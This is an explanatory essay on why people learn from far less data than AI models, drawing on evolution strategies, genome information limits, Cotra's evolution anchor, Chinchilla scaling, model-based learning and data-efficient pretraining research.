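These totals are only a loose guide to how much data either company needed. Much of the driving happened after the software could already drive, and companies don't train on every mile. They also have to convince regulators and customers that their cars are much safer than a teenager who has just passed a driving test. Still, the comparison points to a real difference, because nobody has built a system that learns about the world in general for the equivalent of 16 years and then learns to drive in 20 hours, as people routinely do.

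Patel finds the same difference in office work. He describes an industry, already earning billions of dollars a year, that hires experts to write examples and marking schemes for training models in narrow skills, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, far more teachers than an educated person needs to learn a new programming language. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

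This suggests that a model needs between a hundred and a few thousand times as many attempts per problem as a person, and it probably needs more problems too. This is about the best estimate available of the gap in adding a skill, but it isn't a controlled measurement. Patel relies on job advertisements and common training methods, which show what companies pay for. A company may buy ten times as many examples as a model needs to learn a skill if the extra ones make the product slightly more reliable.

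Robots are a stronger case. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to train robots to do complex, open-ended jobs on their own. The hardware is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

### Learning within a session

Models need the least data when they can learn without changing their parameters. A frontier model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once, which is about as much data as a person would need.

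ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this kind of learning. It consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. Under the rule announced at launch, the score for a completed level is:

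level score = (person's actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that needs as many actions as the person gets full marks. One that needs twice as many gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. So a low score can mean that a system failed to finish, or that it finished but took many more actions than the person.

Frontier models scored below 1 percent at launch, so on nearly every level they either failed to finish or needed many times more actions than people. Yet such models could learn a notation from one example. We can't infer from these scores how well newer models would do.

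A model's score in games like these also depends on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can look back on. People can use their own memory, so it is arguably fair to let a model use a memory system its makers built for it. But using the same harness for every model is a safer way to judge progress.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that models learn new things in general as fast as people do, because the games are short and self-contained, and a company can train its model on many similar ones.

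A model also loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, unless someone saves it as notes or uses it for more training, whereas a person who works out a new game on Monday still knows it on Friday.

Learning this quickly also seems to require a lot of earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the BabyLM models by prompting alone, but found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning to appear. They cite work from 2022 in which the internal mechanism behind it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times the 200 million words a person meets by adulthood. Better training methods might lower the threshold, but people can learn a new game from a few tries long before adulthood.

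## How does evolution compare with gradient descent as a search?

A popular explanation for why people learn from so little data is that evolution gave them the equivalent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. To judge this, we need to know how much information evolution can find and pass on, and how it compares with gradient descent.

People often confuse two ways of comparing evolution with gradient descent. One gives both methods the same job of tuning a network's parameters. The other follows biology, where evolution searches for a design that can learn and each animal then does its own learning. Gradient descent is much better at tuning a network from scratch, but we can infer little from this about how brains came about, because evolution never had to set each synapse.

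### Tuning the same network

Gradient descent needs the gradient, the list of slopes for all the parameters. The standard way to calculate it is backpropagation. The computer runs the network once (a forward pass), keeps the intermediate results and then works backwards from the error. The slopes in each layer depend on those in the next, so the computer can reuse its results instead of starting again for every parameter. Working backwards takes one to two times as much computation as the forward pass. Calculating the whole gradient therefore takes as much computation as two to three forward passes, however many parameters the network has.

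Without backpropagation, we could nudge one parameter at a time, running the network again each time to see how the error changes. A network with 7 billion parameters would need about 7 billion forward passes for a single step.

Evolution strategies change all the parameters at once. The computer makes a population of copies of the network, adds different random numbers to the parameters of each copy, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original network by a weighted average of the random changes:

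update = step size × average of (score × random change)

The scores are relative to the population's average, so the network moves towards the better copies and away from the worse ones. On average the update points along the gradient, but any single update is very noisy, because one score has to stand for billions of random changes. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how noisy it is when the reward changes in a straight line near the original network:

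noise ÷ signal ≈ √(number of parameters ÷ number of copies)

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times the signal. Making them equal would take 7 billion copies, which is no better than nudging the parameters one at a time.

This seemed to limit the method to small networks. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a network by trial and reward. But they used populations of about 10,000 for networks of at most a few million parameters, and with a population that size, the noise for 3 million parameters is only 17 times the signal.

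*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) then showed that 30 copies were enough to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model for a particular purpose. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement learning methods on all seven models, with the same number of scored answers. They raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 31 to 67 percent correct, while the better of the two reinforcement learning methods reached 55 percent.

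This doesn't mean that random changes beat an exact gradient, because reinforcement learning is also a noisy form of trial and error. An answer in Countdown is either right or wrong, so backpropagation has no smooth error to start from. Reinforcement learning instead samples answers and makes the words of the good ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is noisier than evolution strategies because it makes a random choice at every word, while evolution strategies make their random changes once per copy of the model.

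Evolution strategies are also useful when the goal depends on several answers at once. For instance, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model so that its answers agree with its reports about its own knowledge.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

A network can tolerate a lot of noise if nearly all of it falls in directions that don't affect the task. If only 3,000 independent directions matter, the noise in those directions is √(3,000 ÷ 30) = 10 times the signal in one step. Counting the signal from one step as one unit, the signal adds up to 500 units if the gradient keeps pointing the same way for 500 steps. The noise partly cancels, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 220 units. The network therefore moves mostly the right way in the directions that affect the task, despite drifting far in the others.

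Fine-tuning seems to depend on few directions. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) cite a 2020 finding that it often works within a small random subspace of the parameters, and a 2026 finding that a model can learn mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters. Good directions are also easy to find by chance in many pretrained models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, for 12 of 18 models, random changes produced versions that did better on school maths problems.

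Dailey and colleagues found that the method can work even when none of the copies is better than the original. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, the original kept improving even after all 30 copies became worse than it partway through. In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes all have nearly the same length, so they do about the same damage. The copies' scores still differ in ways that show which changes point in a good direction, and the weighted average combines those changes. Taking a small step towards the best copy alone also helped, but less.

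The scores from this experiment contain little information. It ran for 500 steps with 30 copies, which gives 15,000 scores, each based on 800 puzzles. If a score is the number of puzzles solved, it has 801 possible values and carries less than 10 bits, so all the scores together carry at most 150,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. The random changes are unrelated to Sudoku, so the model, whose parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, can't have gained more than about 19 kilobytes of information about the task from the training.

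Nineteen kilobytes may be enough to bring out an ability that a pretrained model nearly has, but not to teach an untrained model English. This fits the finding in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that pretraining needs large populations, even though methods with a single random direction per update can work for fine-tuning. Backpropagation is much better suited to pretraining because it gets a separate slope for every parameter from every example.

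Drift in directions that don't matter for one task could also damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues, cited in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), conclude that evolution strategies make language models forget. But when Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a model to give shorter answers, it stayed closer to its original behaviour than it did under reinforcement learning.

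### How much can selection add to a genome?

Natural selection acts on genomes rather than synapses, and what an animal learns during its life doesn't enter the genome it passes on. Evolution's counterpart in AI is therefore researchers' search for better designs, not gradient descent.

In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay calculated how fast selection can add information to a genome. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of the children survive in each generation.

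If the animals reproduce without sex, the population gains about one bit of information per generation, because survival selects one of two halves of the children, which is a single yes-or-no choice. Two good mutations that arise in different families can't combine in one descendant, so the families compete and one of the mutations is lost.

Sex mixes the genes of different families, and this makes selection much faster. If half the positions are good, the number of good ones varies between children by about √G ÷ 2, just as the number of heads varies when you toss G coins. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average by 0.8 times that amount:

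gain per generation ≈ 0.8 × √G ÷ 2 = 0.4 × √G

For a genome with 100 million positions that matter, this is 4,000 positions per generation. Mixing then restores much of the variation, so selection can act again. Evolution strategies benefit similarly because their weighted average combines good changes from different copies.

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees perhaps 7 million years ago, or about 280,000 generations. Without sexual reproduction, selection could have added 280,000 bits (35 kilobytes) since then. With sexual reproduction, the model's rate would fill all 100 million positions several times over, so genome size would be the tighter limit.

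MacKay's rate is an upper limit. Reaching it would require half of every generation to die because of its genes, and every position in the genome to affect fitness independently. In reality, many deaths are due to chance, and new mutations keep undoing what selection has achieved.

### Is evolution our pretraining?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Much of it probably does nothing for the brain, or nothing at all. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that only about 8 percent of the genome is under selection, which would be 60 megabytes. Genome size is also a poor guide to complexity. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

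A brain has at least 10^14 synapses. If each stores 5 bits, they hold 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 60 terabytes. That is more than 80,000 times what the genome can hold, so a baby can't inherit all its synapse strengths the way a copy of a model gets all its parameters.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), where he considered the brain's wiring rather than its connection strengths. Specifying which of 10^11 neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, the list of about 7,500 connections between 302 neurons would fit in 8 kilobytes, and the genome can hold about 25 megabytes.

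Zador concluded that evolution had provided a great deal despite the bottleneck. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours, which leaves little time for learning. He argued that the genome contains rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule such as "connect each cell to its neighbours" is short, but it can set up millions of connections.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rejects the idea that evolution is our pretraining because the genome is too small. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so the genome has no room for anything like the model's parameters. The 3-gigabyte figure allows a whole byte per letter, and the correct figure is a quarter of that, which makes the objection stronger. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define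 what the brain counts as an error, while the equivalent of setting the parameters happens during life.

One reply is that a network's weights might be compressible. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) by training small "genomes" to generate the weights of larger networks. Some genomes were at least a hundred times smaller than the weights they generated, yet the resulting networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. A compact genome can therefore encode a skill, at least for fairly simple tasks such as recognising images, but this doesn't show that 60 megabytes could encode what a language model learns from trillions of words.

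A stronger reply is that a few bits of good design can replace a lot of data. Suppose an image has a million pixels and a network's first layer has a million units. Connecting every pixel to every unit takes 10^12 weights. If the units all use the same 3-by-3 detector, each at its own place in the image, the layer needs only 9 weights. An engineer can write this rule in one line of code, and the network then doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part of the image. A small genome can likewise save a lot of learning, even though its size limits how much knowledge it can contain.

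Even so, evolution can't have prepared us for the content of most of what we learn. Our ancestors' survival never depended on knowing French irregular verbs or organic chemistry, whereas a language model's pretraining data includes both.

Patel also points out that a pretrained model still lags behind humans when learning a new skill. If evolution had given us only a stock of knowledge, a model with its own stock should be able to catch up. But this objection doesn't rule out the idea that evolution improved how we learn, because a better learning method would help with every later skill too.

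Evolution could have provided the brain's architecture, learning rules, reward functions and some instincts, and these could account for much of the gap in data. But it didn't set the brain's parameters, as pretraining does for a model.

### How much computation did evolution use?

If evolution's main product was a learner, we could try to estimate how much computation it took to find one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates how much computation all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation is her "evolution anchor", one of several yardsticks in a larger forecast.

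Cotra starts by estimating that animals have had neurons for about 600 million years. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

Next she needs the number of animals and the computation each one performs. Most animals are tiny. There are 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes (a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*) alive at any time, and Cotra takes 10^21 as the average population. She allows each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, which is close to one FLOP per second for each of the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. The total is then:

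10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Large brains would add little to the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there were far fewer people for nearly all of human history.

Cotra's text also refers to "~1 billion years" of evolution, which would make the total 3 × 10^41, but this difference is trivial compared with her uncertainty about the population. Another version of the calculation, in *Biological Anchors*, uses 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s and gives the same total. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* starts from energy instead and suggests an upper limit of 1.8 × 10^40.

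### Is 10^41 FLOP an upper bound?

Some forecasters treat the anchor as an upper bound. They argue that blind evolution produced human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, so engineers should need no more. Cotra estimates a 90 percent chance that this amount or less would have been enough to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods.

The calculation covers only the computation inside nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment for the animals, a problem Nuño Sempere raised in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*. A commenter replied that if the simulation could use another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment without changing the total much, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 10^10 FLOP/s. A 10-by-10-metre plot would get 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for detailed video-game physics.

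But the same budget allows only 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings, less than its nervous system uses. If simulating the soil and water in detail took 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. Cotra thinks the environment is unlikely to account for most of the computation, because video games take about as much computation to run as the AI systems that play them. Nobody knows how simple an environment can be and still produce intelligence.

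*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further and argues that neurons have no special status in evolution. Selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, so a worm's gut and the soil around it matter as much as its synapses. The essay therefore counts atoms and arrives at 10^70 operations. But its inputs multiply to only 10^60: 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds.

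Even 10^60 is only a guess at the computation needed to imitate everything that happened during evolution, and an engineer who wants an intelligent animal doesn't have to simulate its kidneys atom by atom. But the essay is right that counting only neurons assumes everything else can be replaced by something that takes little computation.

Evolution also wasted much of its computation. Most of those 10^21 worms weren't our ancestors, and selection in most species favoured traits such as disease resistance over intelligence. Cotra notes that populations were as large as their habitats could support, not the size that would minimise the computation needed for the search, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. An engineer could use smaller populations and less noisy tests.

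Evolution might have needed far less than 10^41 FLOP if populations had been smaller. In MacKay's model, the gain per generation doesn't depend on the size of the population, as long as it is large enough to keep its variation. If a million worms could do the work of 10^21 worms, their share of the computation would fall from 10^41 to 10^26 FLOP. Most of the total would then come from our later ancestors, who had much bigger brains. 100,000 early humans at 10^15 FLOP/s for 2 million years come to about 6 × 10^33 FLOP. These population sizes are guesses, and small populations are less likely to come across rare useful mutations.

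Existing AI also suggests that the anchor is too high for many abilities. By Cotra's estimate, training AlphaStar to play StarCraft at Grandmaster level took about 10^23 FLOP. The worms in her evolution estimate perform that much computation every hundredth of a second, and evolution achieved far less in any such period.

### Would evolution succeed again?

Using the anchor as an upper bound also assumes that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned this in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who wonders about the origin of intelligence must live on a planet where it evolved, however rarely that happens. Suppose intelligence evolves on one in a million planets with animals. The people on that planet would see a history like ours and might also estimate 10^41 FLOP. But an engineer simulating such planets from the beginning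 would need a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOP.

We can't tell how likely intelligence was to evolve from the fact that it took only a few hundred million years. A planet stays habitable for a limited time, so any intelligent species must have evolved before that time ran out. Such a species would find that intelligence had evolved fairly quickly, even if it usually doesn't evolve at all.

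Animals outside our own line of descent are better evidence. Octopuses and crows are good at solving problems. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. We could exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness suggests that evolution can get from simple nerves to a fairly capable brain without extraordinary luck. We have no such evidence for the last step to human-level intelligence, because no other line of descent has taken it.

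The strength of the objection also depends on how we should reason about our own existence, which philosophers dispute. The self-indication assumption tells us to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes it more likely that intelligence evolves easily, which largely removes the objection. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. If the universe is large enough to contain some observers even when intelligence rarely evolves, then finding ourselves on a planet where it did evolve tells us little about how rare that is. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection is either wholly or moderately defused, depending on which approach is right.

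The objection matters most for someone who plans to evolve intelligence starting from worms. AI researchers already have networks that learn language, and they can study working brains, so they don't need to repeat all of evolution's lucky steps. They may still lack something that was very hard for evolution to find, but we can't infer from the 10^41 FLOP figure how hard it will be for them to find.

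## Why do people learn from so much less data?

Evolution may have given people a better way of learning than any AI developers have found, but that explains little until we know what makes it better. An essay on the forum LessWrong considers the possible answers and concludes that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection. Byrnes, who replied in the comments, and Patel both think a large difference remains.

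How much less data people need depends on the task. A frontier model trains on about 200,000 times as many words as an adult has encountered, while an already trained model learning a new skill makes perhaps a hundred to a few thousand times as many attempts per problem as a person. An explanation for one of these gaps may not explain much of the other.

### Prior knowledge

An adult who starts a new video game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that spikes hurt, but a network with random weights doesn't. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by making it harder to use. They built a game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door, then redrew it in several versions whose pictures gave fewer and fewer clues. The layout, rules and shortest route stayed the same. A different group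 of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Usable surfaces hidden among similar textures | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Usable surfaces hidden, and no two drawn alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
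| Plain blocks, with decoys everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Two very general assumptions mattered more than knowing what a key is for. One is that anything that stands out is worth investigating, and the other is that things that look alike behave alike.

The same researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, and the agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When they replaced the game's pictures with uninformative ones, people needed 6,500 key presses and the agent still needed about 4 million. In the larger game, hiding every cue made people 11 times slower. If it slowed them as much in the smaller game, the gap would shrink from 1,300-fold to about 120-fold, so visual knowledge would account for roughly one of the three orders of magnitude.

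This probably understates how much prior knowledge helps. The players still knew how gravity works and what the arrow keys do, and many gave up on the hardest version, so the average leaves out the slowest people. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they could barely finish themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

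Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, people walked straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

In the comments on the LessWrong essay, a reader pointed to a 2021 system that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do, after its designers had built in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. Another reader objected that the system wasn't deep learning and so proved nothing about the gap between deep learning and people. But if an ordinary learning method nearly matches people once it has the right assumptions, those assumptions probably account for most of people's advantage in games like these.

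A child's learning is harder to explain this way, because the child has to get the assumptions from somewhere. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies have a primitive notion of objects by two months, which suggests that evolution supplied some of them. Babies don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months, so whatever they learn in between comes from less than two years of experience.

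### Size

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that today's frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so perhaps people learn from little data because their brains are so large.

The usual way to test this is the Chinchilla law, a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 after training more than 400 language models. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

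L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The program that Hoffmann and colleagues used had stopped before it reached the best fit.

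| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 constants | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| 2024 corrections | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

Patel asks how much data we could save by making the model infinitely large. We start with a compute-optimal model, one that splits its training computation between size and data in the best way. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a model with 1 percent more parameters gets about 1 percent less data. The size term then falls by a percent of its value, and the data term rises by b percent of its value. At the best split these changes cancel out:

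a × size term = b × data term

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B ÷ D^b.

If N now grows without limit, the size term vanishes. The data term can rise to fill the space it leaves without making the total loss any worse, so a smaller amount of data, D′, is enough:

B ÷ D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B ÷ D^b

D ÷ D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This is about 8.5 (1.84^3.51) with the 2022 constants and about 7 (2.05^2.73) with the 2024 corrections. Patel rounds it to ten. A model 20 times larger, about the size of a brain by his figures, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 4 to 4.5.

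This is Patel's strongest argument, because even an infinitely large model would remove less than one of the five orders of magnitude between models and people. The size of this reduction depends only on the two exponents, and it is still 6.4-fold if we include five unusual runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

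The factor depends on how many tokens per parameter we start with. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has seen 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of the optimal 20 or so, then by the scaling law an infinitely large model would need 160 to 200 times less data to match it. But a factor of about 23 in that reduction comes from undoing the decision to train such a small model on so much text. Patel's starting point is reasonable for the largest models, since 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens come to 20 tokens per parameter.

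A more serious problem is how far he extrapolates. A brain-sized network trained on the words an adult has met would have about two tokens for every million parameters. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4, and the law fitted them badly. These runs had much higher losses than other models trained with similar amounts of computation. A huge model trained on little data with the usual recipe may therefore do even worse than the law predicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the law's recommended split of computation between model size and data, but that split is meant for ordinary training, where data isn't scarce.

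A different recipe would have different constants. Patel says this wouldn't change the nature of the result, but that's true only if the exponents stay near their present values. If both were 0.1, making the model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 1,000. Nobody has measured exponents like that for language models, but the law doesn't rule them out for brains.

People also don't belong on the curve. As the LessWrong essay points out, language models were already better than people at predicting the next word by 2022. What people learn from their 200 million words doesn't give them a low loss on text, so we can't use the law to work out how much data a model would need to match them.

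Network size may matter more for self-driving cars, because the network that steers has to fit on a computer in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, compared with the essay's figure of about 150 trillion synapses in the brain. The essay estimates a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

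Byrnes doesn't believe that "brains are like enormous language models", though he accepts that the story is coherent. Brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a language model. He also doubts that size or cost stops engineers from building a car that learns to drive as a teenager does. He thinks nobody knows an algorithm that would do it.

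### Practising in imagination

A machine that can predict the results of its actions can practise without taking them. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning, where "model" means a model of the world.

EfficientZero V2 learns to summarise each game screen as a set of numbers and to predict how an action will change them. Before each move, it picks a few candidate actions and uses its predictions to look ahead from each. It drops the less promising half, looks further ahead from the rest, and repeats this until one action is left. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone, so the network can learn from the result. The system also goes back over old play with its latest network to work out what it should have done, so it can learn from the same real move many times.

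According to the LessWrong essay, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then trained inside that simulation without playing the real game. It was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, a task that takes thousands of decisions in a row, and it clearly beat earlier methods that had used 100 times as much data. Even when it had the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

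Byrnes objects that savings of this kind don't bring machines closer to people. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 games with a real board to learn the rules and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". He would find that interesting but still regard the 40 million as a very important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People can't add mental practice so freely, because while they replay an earlier conversation they mostly stop paying attention to the current one.

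The objection is convincing if imagination runs at roughly real time. A person who is awake for 16 hours and rehearses through all 8 hours of sleep adds only 50% to their experience. One commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes finds this implausible, and the commenter admitted knowing little neuroscience.

Human imagination might instead get more out of each step. Someone planning a trip thinks "drive to the airport, then check in" and leaves out every turn of the wheel, so a few seconds of thought can cover hours of events. The same commenter thinks this is crucial to how people learn from little experience, and has seen few AI systems that can do it. If that's right, people may need far less imagined practice than AlphaZero did, though nobody has measured how much less.

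Byrnes's objection hardly matters to engineers. If real driving is expensive and computation is cheap, imagined driving saves money whatever we call it. Imagined practice has been less useful for language models so far, because developers mostly train them by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where running the real test usually costs less than imagining the result.

### Rewards from evolution

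The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that evolution's most important discovery was what the brain should try to learn. The genome may be too small to hold much knowledge, but it can hold a set of rewards and error signals, such as pain, hunger, curiosity and the pleasure of other people's attention. Good rewards reduce the amount of data a learner needs by giving it useful feedback long before it achieves anything.

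Curiosity is the best evidence for this. Dubey and colleagues gave their agent a small game whose only reward came at the end. A standard method was still far from finishing after 10 million steps. An agent with an added reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict finished in about 4 million. Agent57, which also used rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in its benchmark, including some where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

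But since AI researchers already use curiosity rewards, curiosity can explain the remaining gap only if the brain's version is much better. Many of our other rewards suit the life of a primate, and it's hard to see how a taste for sugar helps anyone learn contract law. According to the LessWrong essay, even Byrnes, who has written extensively about the brain's rewards, seems to think they explain little of the gap. He attributes most of it to a kind of model-based learning that nobody has discovered yet. Marblestone's idea could still be right, but we can't measure how much of the gap it explains without an experiment that removes a reward from a learner like the brain.

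### Choosing what to learn from

A child can ask what an unfamiliar word means, but a language model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next, even if it can already predict that text.

A learner that can choose its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a learner has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a material melts. If it can choose which temperatures to test, it can halve the range each time, and ten tests narrow it down to a tenth of a degree. With randomly chosen temperatures, it would need about 2,000 tests to do as well on average. Few real problems are this simple, because a learner often can't tell where the gaps in its knowledge are.

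People also learn mostly on-policy, meaning from feedback on their own attempts. A commenter on the essay thinks this difference is important and expects AI training to become more on-policy, and more data-efficient as a result. But on-policy learning can't be enough by itself, because reinforcement learning already gives models feedback on their own attempts, and they still need hundreds or thousands of attempts per task. It probably also matters that people can work out why an attempt failed and decide what to try next.

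Good teaching doesn't seem to explain the difference either. In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants gained little from ordering the text to aid learning, such as from easy to hard. The essay adds that children learn most of what they know without anything like a syllabus.

### Nobody needed to save data

Until recently, developers had little reason to care how much data a model used, because internet text was plentiful and computation was the expensive part. According to the essay, training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text, but using more text was usually cheaper.

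*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3 percent. The paper studies how good a model can get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Its experiments used 200 million tokens, which happens to be about the number of words a person hears or reads by adulthood.

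With the usual recipe, models that had too many parameters or made too many passes over the text began to memorise it and got worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, fixed this by making memorising harder. At the best setting, about 30 times the usual one, larger models kept improving, and the exponent for size rose to 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla law.

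Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. This helps because models that start from different random weights tend to learn different patterns. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers estimate a single model of any size would.

To convert a lower loss into an amount of data, we can use the formula for the usual recipe in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), with D in billions of tokens:

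loss = 1.89 + 1.30 ÷ D^0.23

Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models trained on their 200 million tokens would reach a loss of 3.17. By the formula, the usual recipe would need 1.07 billion tokens to do as well, or about 5 times as many (they report 5.17). The best ensemble they actually trained reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of 3.75.

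They got a larger saving when they added a skill to a model that already knew a lot. They trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies scored slightly higher on average than a model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens. They call this a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, though some of it came from choosing better settings than the original developers had.

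### How much data can computation replace?

Later work has raised the multiple. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as many words as a twelve-year-old has encountered. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps and saved a copy each time the model stopped changing much, which gave them many different models from a few long runs. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to the more useful ones.

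After 960 passes over the text, the new method reached the same loss that a reference program called nanochat would reach with 12.9 times as much data. An ordinary ensemble had already matched nanochat with about 10 times the data after 256 passes, so most of the gain came from ensembling and heavy weight decay. Returns were also falling fast, since going from 256 passes to 960 raised the new method's multiple only from 12 to 12.9. Over the 960 passes, the models processed 96 billion tokens in total, which replaced about 1.2 billion tokens of new text.

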